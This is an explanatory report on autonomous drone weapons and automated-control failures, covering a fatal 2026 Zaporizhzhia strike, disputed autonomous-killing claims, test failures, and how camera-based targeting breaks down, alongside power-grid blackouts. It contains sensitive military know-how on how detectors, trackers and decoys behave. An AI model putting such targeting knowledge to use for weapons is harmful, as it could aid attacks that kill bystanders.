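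On 6 July, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a gas station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried images of the terrain, which they could compare with their camera view to stay on course. The operators had chosen the station but let the software pick what to hit there, most likely a propane tank.

One drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries. Other drones hit the city that day, and by evening officials had counted one death and ten injuries across all the attacks, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*.

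The explosion, the deaths and the wall are not in doubt, but the drone's autonomy is an inference. Some of the evidence for it is much better than the rest. The missing antenna and the group's radio silence suggest that nobody was flying the drones. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that this does not show that software chose the target, because a drone without an antenna could follow a programmed route to a fixed point. Many drones do, and a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones flying into Russia use pre-programmed routes.

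The stronger evidence comes from the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that sells from $249. Ukrainian officials said that the module was unencrypted, so their experts could read both the terrain images and the code, which listed the types of object the drone was trained to attack. The list suggests that the drone could pick out targets itself, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have little use for one.

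However, the public has to rely on the officials' account of what was on the module. The New York Times reporters who broke the story saw two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in their photographs were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Ukrainian experts know these weapons well, but they may not be impartial because they are at war with the army that launched them.

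Even a perfect copy of the code would show only what the drone could do, not whether the software had already locked on to a tank, was still searching, or had lost its way when the drone hit the wall. A recording from the drone's camera might settle this, but investigators do not seem to have described one.

According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* both reported her claim without that condition. The next case may be harder to prove, since Russia could hide the same evidence by encrypting the module.

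### Malfunction or unlawful attack?

Nobody has publicly established why the drone hit the building. It may have been unable to sense obstacles or misjudged its height. Ukrainian defences brought down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia that day, so gunfire or jamming could also have sent this one off course. A human pilot with a poor video link might also have hit the building. The crash, which killed three people, may therefore have had nothing to do with how the software recognised targets.

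The Zaporizhzhia drone's choice of a gas station was not a malfunction. 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* reports that Russian forces hit gas stations in several Ukrainian cities that week. A drone set fire to one in Sumy on 4 July, and another drone hit one in Kharkiv on 6 July. An attack on a station in Izium on 5 July killed a 19-year-old worker. Early reports said the weapon was Tornado-S rocket artillery, which doesn't search for gas stations, so if those reports are right, a person must have picked that one. A person also decided to train the Zaporizhzhia drone's software on propane tanks, if the investigators have read the code correctly.

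Whether the choice was a crime depends on facts that are not public. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian objects. A gas station can lose that protection if it supplies an army, but the attacker must still weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians. Ukrainian authorities opened a war-crimes case at once, which they could do without knowing what had guided the drone. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that it had no pilot.

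The strike was most likely both an unlawful attack and a malfunction. People sent an explosive drone at a gas station beside an apartment building, and a failure in flight then determined who died. Colonel Minaiev's remark that "Machines are making decisions to strike" applies only to the last part of the flight, when the software was supposed to pick an object to hit.

Autonomy did remove one possible safeguard, because an operator with a video link might have seen people near the building and steered the drone away. But this would have helped only if the operator wanted to spare them, and Russia's other attacks on gas stations that week give little reason to think the operator would have.

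Zaporizhzhia has since adapted. The city now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and workers have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting may well save the tanks, but it is harder to predict what a drone will attack if it can't find a tank.

### Failures in American tests

American drones have failed in less deadly ways. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported a series of problems with products from Anduril, which makes the Altius. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* collects summaries of the coverage, most of them written by software.

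The most worrying failure happened during a US Navy exercise, when uncrewed boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, stopped responding to commands and shut down. Shutting down is often a safe response to a software fault in a factory machine, but it made these boats a hazard to the vessels moving around them. Navy personnel warned of extreme risk and possible loss of life if nobody corrected the problem.

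An interceptor from Anduril's anti-drone system started a large fire during a test. Two Altius drones crashed during US military trials, one of which fell 8,000 feet. Soldiers in Ukraine found that their Altius drones often crashed, missed targets and performed badly when jammed, and eventually stopped using them.

The OECD's monitor treats these events as malfunctions of AI systems because the products contain AI, but that doesn't show that AI caused them. The summaries do not give a cause for the 8,000-foot fall, which could have resulted from a dead battery or a broken control surface. Jamming can defeat a drone that has no AI. The boats are the clearest case of a software failure, but their software failed to accept commands, and ordinary control code can fail in the same way. No machine attacked the wrong person or object in any of the reported failures.

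Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development, and that tests exist to find them. This is a fair defence of the two Altius crashes in trials, in which nobody appears to have been hurt. It also partly applies to the fire, although a test range should be prepared for an interceptor to burn. The defence is weaker for the boats, because a test that exposes sailors to a fault can hurt them before anyone learns from it. It does not apply to Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat.

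Anduril delivered Altius drones to Taiwan in August 2025, three months before the test crashes became public. This timing further weakens the defence, because tests that find faults protect customers best when they happen before delivery.

Other suppliers had accidents in the same year. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the first, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had each built one of the boats. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while being towed, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He was not seriously hurt.

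A person familiar with the two accidents told Reuters that both involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. These failures are more like the confusion over who was steering the USS John S. McCain than like anything that happened in Zaporizhzhia.

### Two earlier claims of autonomous killing

Stories about killer drones often go beyond the evidence. In 2023, a US Air Force officer told a story about a drone that killed its own operator in a simulation, but he later said he had been describing a thought experiment. Two other claims involve weapons used in real wars, and each has been reported as the first time a machine killed people autonomously.

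The older account comes from the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. In a report published in March 2021, the panel described the 2020 retreat from Tripoli of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that combat drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack quadcopter, had hunted down these troops. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

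This is evidence that someone used the Kargu-2 in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack by itself. The panel did not say that any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it attacked, or attribute any deaths to one. Its sentence about the pursuit also covered ordinary remotely piloted drones. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the Kargu-2 cannot attack a target unless an operator gives the command. STM had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published nothing that contradicts this.

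The second, more direct claim came in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". The quadcopters had no video link and searched for and attacked targets without human approval. Human-piloted drones flown over afterwards showed that they had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)).

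Unlike the UN panel, Kokhanovskyy says plainly that autonomous drones killed people. But he makes and supplies drones, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the whole claim comes from him and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially denies fielding such weapons, but that denial has become harder to maintain because the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since spoken openly about the tests in Crimea. His statement makes the 2024 test more believable but does not confirm it.

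Kokhanovskyy did not describe the test as a failure, and nothing in his account shows that the drones hit anything they shouldn't have. But it also gives little reason to think they could have avoided doing so. He said, "Everything it sees will be killed." Someone watching the area afterwards could count a dead soldier, but could not easily tell whether the software had recognised him as a soldier. The test seems to have stopped after one mission. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved, though Ukraine could equally have stopped for legal or political reasons.

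The table lists the cases by date. The ratings in the last column show how well the evidence supports the description of each event, including any claim of autonomy.

| Date | System | Degree of autonomy | Failure | Harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kargu-2 quadcopters, Libya | Able to attack without a data link, in the UN panel's view; mode of use unknown | None reported | No death attributed to a Kargu-2 | Weak on autonomous use |
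| 2024 | Ten Ukrainian quadcopters near Chasiv Yar | Full, with no link to an operator | None reported | "A couple of" Russian soldiers and a truck | Weak: one developer's account |
| Before November 2025 | Altius drones in Ukraine | Unclear for these flights | Crashes, missed targets, trouble with jamming | Lost drones; no injuries reported | Moderate: press reports |
| 2025 | Navy boats running Anduril's Lattice | Steered by software, with people supervising | Stopped responding to commands and shut down | None reported; Navy personnel warned of possible deaths | Fairly strong: press reports of Navy warnings |
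| 2025 | Anduril anti-drone interceptor | Unclear | Started a fire during a test | Fire damage | Moderate: press reports |
| 2025 | Saronic and BlackSea drone boats | Steered by software during the collision; under tow in the other accident | One boat hit a stalled boat; another accelerated under tow | Captain thrown into the water | Strong on the collision, which Reuters had on video; moderate on the causes |
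| 2025 | Two Altius drones in US trials | Unclear for these flights | Crashed, one from 8,000 feet | Lost drones | Fairly strong on the crashes; cause not public |
| 6 July 2026 | Molniya drone, Zaporizhzhia | No pilot; software probably chose the object to attack | Hit a building on its approach | Three civilians killed | Strong on the deaths; moderate on autonomous targeting |

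## How does software that finds and follows a target fail?

The cause of the Zaporizhzhia crash is not public, but there is public information about how this kind of guidance works. Software that uses a camera to fly a drone to a target works in stages, and researchers have tested most of these stages on aerial photographs and video. The tests can't show how well a particular weapon performs, but they show which conditions make the software perform worse, and by roughly how much.

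### One flight, stage by stage

Suppose an army sends a drone to find and hit a military truck at a depot behind the front, with no radio link to a pilot.

Before it can find a target, a drone has to reach the area, and most drones navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. A drone can instead match its camera's view against stored pictures of the ground. *DiffusionUavLoc* (2025) treats this as a search problem, in which the software looks for the satellite image most similar to the drone's photograph and returns that image's known location. A second step lines up the two pictures precisely. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) found that the search alone located drones poorly.

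Matching gets harder when the ground no longer looks like the stored picture because vegetation has changed with the seasons, night or weather has changed the light, or vehicles have moved. Matching also fails where one place looks much like another. *OrthoTrack* (2026) tested a matching system on 35 drone videos. The system was accurate to within a metre over dense, distinctive city districts, but failed on low flights over roads, where lane markings repeat and traffic moves. Height and camera tilt were only weakly related to the size of the errors.

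Once the drone reaches the search area, a detector draws boxes around possible objects in each camera frame and gives each box a score. Smoke, fog, darkness and distance all reduce the detail it relies on. A person seen from high up may cover only a few pixels. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that one standard detector performed 50 percent worse on drone images than on ground-level photographs.

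Classification gives each box a label, such as truck, bus or tank, and many detectors do this in the same step as drawing the box. Look-alikes and decoys cause errors because the software classifies objects only by appearance. If a decoy looks enough like the tanks in the training images, the software will label it a tank.

More powerful AI helps with classification but has not solved it. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models that can interpret images on 35,491 questions about real drone photographs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, scored highest with 59.88 out of 100. Telling similar vehicles apart remained difficult for the models. Astra is already far too large to run on a small drone, so a better onboard computer alone would not fix the problem.

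Next, the software chooses one of the labelled boxes as the target, perhaps the highest-scoring truck. With last-mile autonomy, a person makes this choice. When software makes it alone, every earlier error carries over, and the software can add another. If none of the boxes contains a real target and the rule is to take the best one available, the drone will attack the wrong thing.

A tracker then follows the chosen box from frame to frame, using its last known position and the new image to find its new position. Fast camera movement, blur and sudden changes in apparent size all disrupt this, and *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) found that current trackers struggle when they occur together. *VL-UniTrack* (2026) compared seven trackers on video of targets that disappeared from view. Their success scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.451 to 0.798 when the target left the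 frame, but only from 0.395 to 0.552 when something hid it completely. This may be because the tracker starts following whatever hides the target. The tests paired a drone with a camera on the ground, an advantage that a lone drone would not have.

Losing a target is often less dangerous than switching to another one. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker that sometimes settled on a similar object nearby, in a plausible position. Software that has lost its target can search again or abort, but software that has switched targets may keep going without detecting the error. *Learning an Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (2024) had already reported that its tracker drifted when targets were hidden, tiny or similar to their surroundings. That tracker ran on an Nvidia Jetson, the same family of computers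 used in the Russian drones.

The last stage turns the target's position in the image into steering commands. Mistakes become harder to correct as the drone gets closer. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared can shift its path by 5 metres in its final second, but by only 1.25 metres in its final half-second. If the tracker finds the right truck again too late, the drone may hit neither that truck nor the one it had been following. Steering can also fail when every earlier stage has worked. A drone with no way to detect obstacles can track its target perfectly and still hit a building on the way, as may have happened in Zaporizhzhia.

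Onboard tracking keeps working when the radio link is jammed, but the pilot loses the chance to notice if the drone is following the wrong truck.

### What happens when conditions change

Many of these failures come from distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. A network learns whatever patterns separate the categories in its training images, including shortcuts that don't hold elsewhere. For example, if every truck in the training set stood on tarmac, the network might rely on the tarmac to identify trucks. It would then score well on similar images but could miss a truck in a field.

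Researchers usually measure a detector by its average precision. This score is higher when the detector finds more of the real objects, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. A perfect detector scores 100. A score of 30 does not mean that the detector finds 30 percent of objects, and scores from different datasets are not comparable.

*LiG-DETR* (2026) trained 14 detectors on 2,030 drone photographs taken under cloud, then tested them on photographs taken in other conditions. The table gives the results for YOLO26-L, from a widely used family of detectors, and for the paper's new detector.

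| Condition | Test images | YOLO26-L | LiG-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, as in training | 1,016 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Sun | 2,201 | 20.6 | 28.4 |
| Dusk | 711 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Fog | 734 | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| Night | 1,892 | 13.5 | 22.0 |
| Rain | 45 | 24.6 | 32.4 |

All 14 detectors did worst at night, when YOLO26-L lost about three-fifths of its score. Its score fell slightly more in sunshine than in fog, although people see better in sunshine. A change in conditions can therefore lower a detector's score even when the new conditions seem easier.

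The photographs in each group of the test show different places, so differences in streets and crowds may explain some of the drop. The 45 rain images are too few to support a firm conclusion, and three detectors scored higher in rain than in the cloudy conditions they had trained on. An army could also do better by training on more varied images, but it would have to know which conditions to include.

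A detector trained in one region can also be less accurate in another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in vehicle detectors, using aerial photographs from places including New Zealand and Utah. Adding AI-generated training images that imitated the new region raised scores by 4 to 23 percent over training on the old region alone. The original detectors had therefore been losing at least some accuracy to differences such as road layout, vegetation and types of vehicle.

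Small changes in viewpoint can make recognition software much less accurate. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), software was tested on recognising the same subject from the air and from the ground. Its first choice was right 36 percent of the time with the drone at 10 metres, and 15.9 percent at 15 metres. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026) cites a test of software that matched different views of the same buildings. Its first choice was right for 58.5 percent of drone photographs but only 1.2 percent of ground photographs.

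An enemy can also deliberately change how its vehicles look. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of undisguised military vehicles. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The camouflaged vehicles were mostly photographed close up from ground level and usually remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was identifying the type of vehicle it had found. A drone's camera looking down from a distance would capture less detail, although the study did not test this.

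Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. The retrained detector scored 69.9 on camouflaged vehicles, recovering a little under half of the loss, and did no worse on the others. The result comes from one detector and 303 camouflaged images, but it suggests that engineers can recover part of the performance lost to a change they foresee.

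### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Engineers can't rely on a detector to signal when conditions have become too unfamiliar. Its scores often look like probabilities, but they may not match how often it is right. If a detector gives 100 objects a score of 90 percent and only 60 of them are what it labelled them, it is overconfident. Distribution shift can cause overconfidence because the misleading patterns that produce a wrong label can also produce a high score.

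*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) argued that a weapon's AI must be able to indicate when its confidence is low. This safeguard would be useful only if the confidence score is accurate. If the software mistakes a bus for a military target with 90 percent confidence, a rule that forbids attacks below 90 percent will not prevent the attack.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, 5 of which are targets. Its detector flags 95 percent of targets and 1 percent of everything else. On average, it will flag 4.75 targets and 9.95 other objects, so about two in three alarms are false.

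If a fraction *p* of the objects are targets, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of the targets and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other objects, then the share of alarms that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p*, which is unrelated to the detector's quality.

This is why a tighter search area helps so much. The table keeps the same detector and changes only what is in the area.

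| Objects in the area | Real targets | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 68% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

Results improve in the second and third rows because the person who drew the search area knew where the targets were. In the last row, that person's information was wrong or out of date, perhaps because the trucks had left, so every alarm is false.

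The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well in the field as it did in testing. A moderate loss of accuracy can make a poor ratio of true to false alarms much worse. For example, if fog cut the detection rate to 70 percent and raised the false alarm rate to 3 percent (both invented figures), the original area would produce 3.5 true alarms and nearly 30 false ones.

A drone with one warhead can attack only one of the objects it flags. If it attacks the first one, the two-in-three figure is a reasonable estimate of its chance of being wrong. It may do better if it surveys the whole area and attacks the object with the highest score. But this works only if real targets score higher than look-alikes, and decoys are designed to score at least as high.

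### Will weapons repeat the problems of self-driving cars?

Armies rarely publish their failures, so *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses evidence from self-driving cars. Companies must report crashes that happen on American public roads while a car's automation is engaged. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that weapons using similar AI will have similar reliability problems.

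Cummings's figures cover self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In half of them, the car may have detected something that was not there, braked hard and been hit from behind. Another 33 percent followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections caused 10 percent and planning mistakes 7 percent. Cummings says developers had anticipated only these last two causes. If so, the other 83 percent of crashes were of kinds that emerged only once the cars were on real roads.

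Her main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath it. The car had no sensor pointing underneath, and its software did not retain the fact that she had just been in front of it. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. This resembles the tracking failures described above, in which software loses an object once it is out of sight.

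The comparison is persuasive about the kinds of failure to expect, because cars and camera-guided drones both use trained networks to recognise objects and work in places full of things their designers did not plan for. A false detection is more dangerous in a weapon, because a car that detects a phantom obstacle brakes, which is usually cautious, whereas a drone that detects a phantom target attacks something.

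The crash figures are less useful for estimating how often weapons will fail. Cummings notes that about 30 percent of crashes involving human drivers are struck-from-behind crashes, compared with 50 percent for self-driving cars. These are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often either group crashes per mile. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and self-driving cars had 60, with 30 struck from behind in each group, the self-driving cars' share would be 50 percent even though they were hit from behind no more often and crashed less overall. Cummings also calls the false detections only "possible", and the data are three years old.

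She also warns against putting generative AI in weapons, but some of her evidence for this is even older. She cites tests of GPT-4 and a figure of 53 percent accuracy in spatial reasoning, which comes from a 2023 study of image generators. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.46 on questions about sizes and distances but only 38.81 on reasoning about viewpoint and how a photograph was taken. Newer models are much better than her examples, but those scores are still too low to trust a model to aim a weapon.

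Cummings is more convincing when she says that every self-driving car company relies on remote staff, who interpret confusing scenes for the car or take over the driving. A car's safety record therefore depends partly on their help, which a drone without a radio link can't get.

A defender of AI guidance could reply that the alternative, a human pilot, also misses often, especially when jamming ruins the video. The Ukrainian hit-rate claims described earlier support this. Even if those claims are exaggerated, a pilot who can't see the target has little chance of hitting it.

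That reply is strong for last-mile autonomy, because the software only has to stay on a target after the pilot's video fails. The tracker can still switch to a neighbouring object, but the fair comparison is with how often a pilot would do so with a broken picture.

The reply is weaker for software that chooses targets, because hit rates don't show what happens on the flights that miss. Suppose pilots hit their targets on two flights out of ten and crash harmlessly on the other eight, while software hits its targets on six, crashes on three and flies accurately into a bus on one. The software's hit rate is three times as high, but it has also killed a busload of people. A more useful comparison would count how often pilots and software hit the wrong object under the same jamming.

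A piloted drone isn't always the realistic alternative to an autonomous one, either. Where jamming is heavy enough to rule out piloted drones, an army without autonomous ones might use artillery or not attack at all. If it would not have attacked, any bystanders the software kills are additional deaths, even if a pilot would have flown worse.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Cummings recommends better testing rather than a ban. But the usual methods for testing software depend on someone having written down what the software should do. These methods can catch faults like the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, which one long test run would have exposed.

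A trained network has no written rule for what a truck looks like. Testers of ordinary software often check that they have run every branch of the code at least once. A single photograph can run nearly all of a typical network's code, so testers learn almost nothing from this check about how the network will handle the next photograph.

Engineers also cannot test every possible input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs can have enormous numbers of inputs too, but engineers can group the inputs that the code treats alike and test a few from each group. Nobody knows how to group inputs reliably for a trained network. Feldman and colleagues point to studies in which networks misclassified images that differed only slightly from ones they had classified correctly.

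Testers run a network on a sample of images and calculate an average score, which can hide serious weaknesses. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on each of three sets of aerial photographs and tested the nine trained detectors on AI-generated scenes. All nine performed below their own average in urban scenes and seven did so in industrial ones, and these are the places where most bystanders live and work.

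Samples also tend to leave out difficult conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that researchers build and test most drone-detection camera systems in clear weather. Those systems look up from the ground rather than down from the air, but either kind of detector has an unknown failure rate in fog if nobody has tested it there.

When programmers fix an ordinary fault, they can usually identify which lines they changed, but retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere. Testers therefore need to repeat the whole test after any retraining, including the parts the old version passed. Panev and colleagues found that adding real photographs of the scene types that detectors handled poorly usually raised scores, by up to 13 points. But when they added the same number of unrelated images, two of the three detectors got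 worse in most scene types.

Cummings thinks simulation alone will never be enough, because it may not reveal failures that nobody expects. Panev and colleagues are more optimistic about artificial images, which in their tests exposed weaknesses that also appeared in real photographs. The two positions are compatible, because a simulator is good at measuring how badly a known condition affects a detector, but someone has to think of the condition first. Panev's team, for example, could compare urban scenes with deserts because they had decided in advance to generate both.

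Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI, where real smoke, dust and vehicles could produce surprises that a simulator would not. But the unexpected failures of self-driving cars appeared on public streets, among people who were not part of any test, and the closest equivalent for a weapon is combat.

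## How have automatic control systems failed in power, transport and aviation networks?

Power grids and air traffic networks are hard to test for a similar reason. Engineers can test a relay or a router on a bench, but they have no spare national network on which to test all the parts together, so some faults appear only in live use. In four of the five failures described here, investigators have not reported machine learning as a cause. The exception is the failure of a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco.

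### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its operators relied on alarm software to alert them when a power line disconnected or a reading from anywhere on the grid went outside set limits.

The alarm software stopped working at 2:14 pm without showing an error, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. General Electric, the supplier, later found that the program had become stuck in a loop because of a race condition, a bug in which two parts of a program change the same data at once and the result depends on their timing. The server running the program failed at 2:41, and the backup server, which had taken over the stalled program, failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's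 computer staff restarted the main server but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

Power lines sag as they heat up. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and automatic protection disconnected them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities telephoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing unusual on their own screens. The regional grid coordinator could not help much, because an analyst had turned off the automatic runs of its monitoring model to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

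At 4:06 the overload reached a line called Sammis–Star. The line had a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line if its readings suggest a short circuit. The relay measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would in a short circuit, but the line was only overloaded. When the relay disconnected it, the failure spread beyond Ohio. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, many of them automatically to avoid damage.

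The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) estimated the cost of the blackout in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout.

The task force blamed FirstEnergy for not understanding its grid's weaknesses, not knowing the grid's condition that afternoon, and not trimming the trees near its lines. It also blamed the regional coordinators for poor support. Working alarms would have shown the operators which lines they had lost, but would not have kept the lines out of the trees. The task force thought cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had nearly two hours to do this after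 the alarms stopped but, like the Patriot crew at Dhahran, they saw nothing on their screens that gave them a reason to act.

### Data centres that disconnected together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia without any grid operator choosing to disconnect it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, described the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

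The trouble began when a surge arrester, a device that protects equipment from lightning, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic protection disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it. Reconnecting usually makes sense because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. But this fault was permanent, so the attempts to reconnect caused more short circuits. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds, and each lowered the voltage in the area for less than a tenth of a second.

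Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries and then to generators. Many of their control systems also count the dips. After three in a minute, a typical system keeps the data centre on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. This rule is reasonable for a single data centre, since a supply that has just failed three times may well fail again. But many data centres in Northern Virginia followed similar rules and experienced the same dips, so they disconnected at almost the same time.

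The grid suddenly had more generation than it needed. Its frequency rose slightly, from 60 to about 60.05 hertz, and the local voltage rose to about 7 percent above nominal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. The event did no serious harm, but NERC warned that grids were not designed to lose so much demand at once and that the amount at risk was growing. The event is a precursor in the strict sense because a larger loss of demand could push the voltage high enough to disconnect power plants as well.

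The rules that disconnected the data centres did not need machine learning. Some of the computers inside may have been running AI, but they drew power from the grid and did not control it.

### Too much voltage in Spain

High voltage disconnected power plants in Spain on 28 April 2025, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

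Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid flows back and forth without doing useful work, and engineers call this reactive power. Long lines carrying little electricity produce it, which raises the voltage, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. To control its voltage, a grid therefore needs enough equipment that can absorb reactive power and respond quickly when the voltage changes.

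ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that wind and solar plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 10 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW will absorb only 5 units when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Conventional power plants had to follow a reference level at least 75 percent of the time, but the rules did not specify how fast they had to respond. Some did not follow the reference as required, and they faced no financial penalty.

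Operators switched the shunt reactors on and off by hand. Before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure, but this left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some reactors because the voltage was low during the swings, and did not reconnect them in time. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The generators then began to disconnect within seconds of each other.

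| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell and the peninsula lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

Spain lost just over 2,000 MW of generation in the first 20 seconds. Generators that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so when they disconnected, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more generators.

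Spain and Portugal had an automatic system that disconnects some customers when a shortage of generation makes the grid's frequency fall too low. It activated but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps balance supply and demand, but it can also make high voltage worse, because it leaves lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

The generators also had little margin for high voltage. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. According to Power Magazine, Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore disconnect while the voltage was still within the permitted range. Many renewable plants also connected to the grid through shared substations. The American research institute EPRI notes that automatic protection disconnected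 these substations during the cascade, which could remove several plants at once.

Some of the protective equipment worked as designed, but some had the wrong settings. The panel found that some generators disconnected at voltages below the limits they had to withstand. Others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish why most of the early disconnections happened.

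The panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, and it lists no machine-learning system among them. In one respect Spain had too little automation, because people switched reactors by hand and could not keep up with a collapse that took 24 seconds. The panel recommends voltage control that responds dynamically.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

The San Francisco case did involve machine learning. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at some of the affected junctions and on nearby streets, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

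Waymo's cars use trained networks to recognise their surroundings and plan their movements. The company said that the cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that a plan was safe. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

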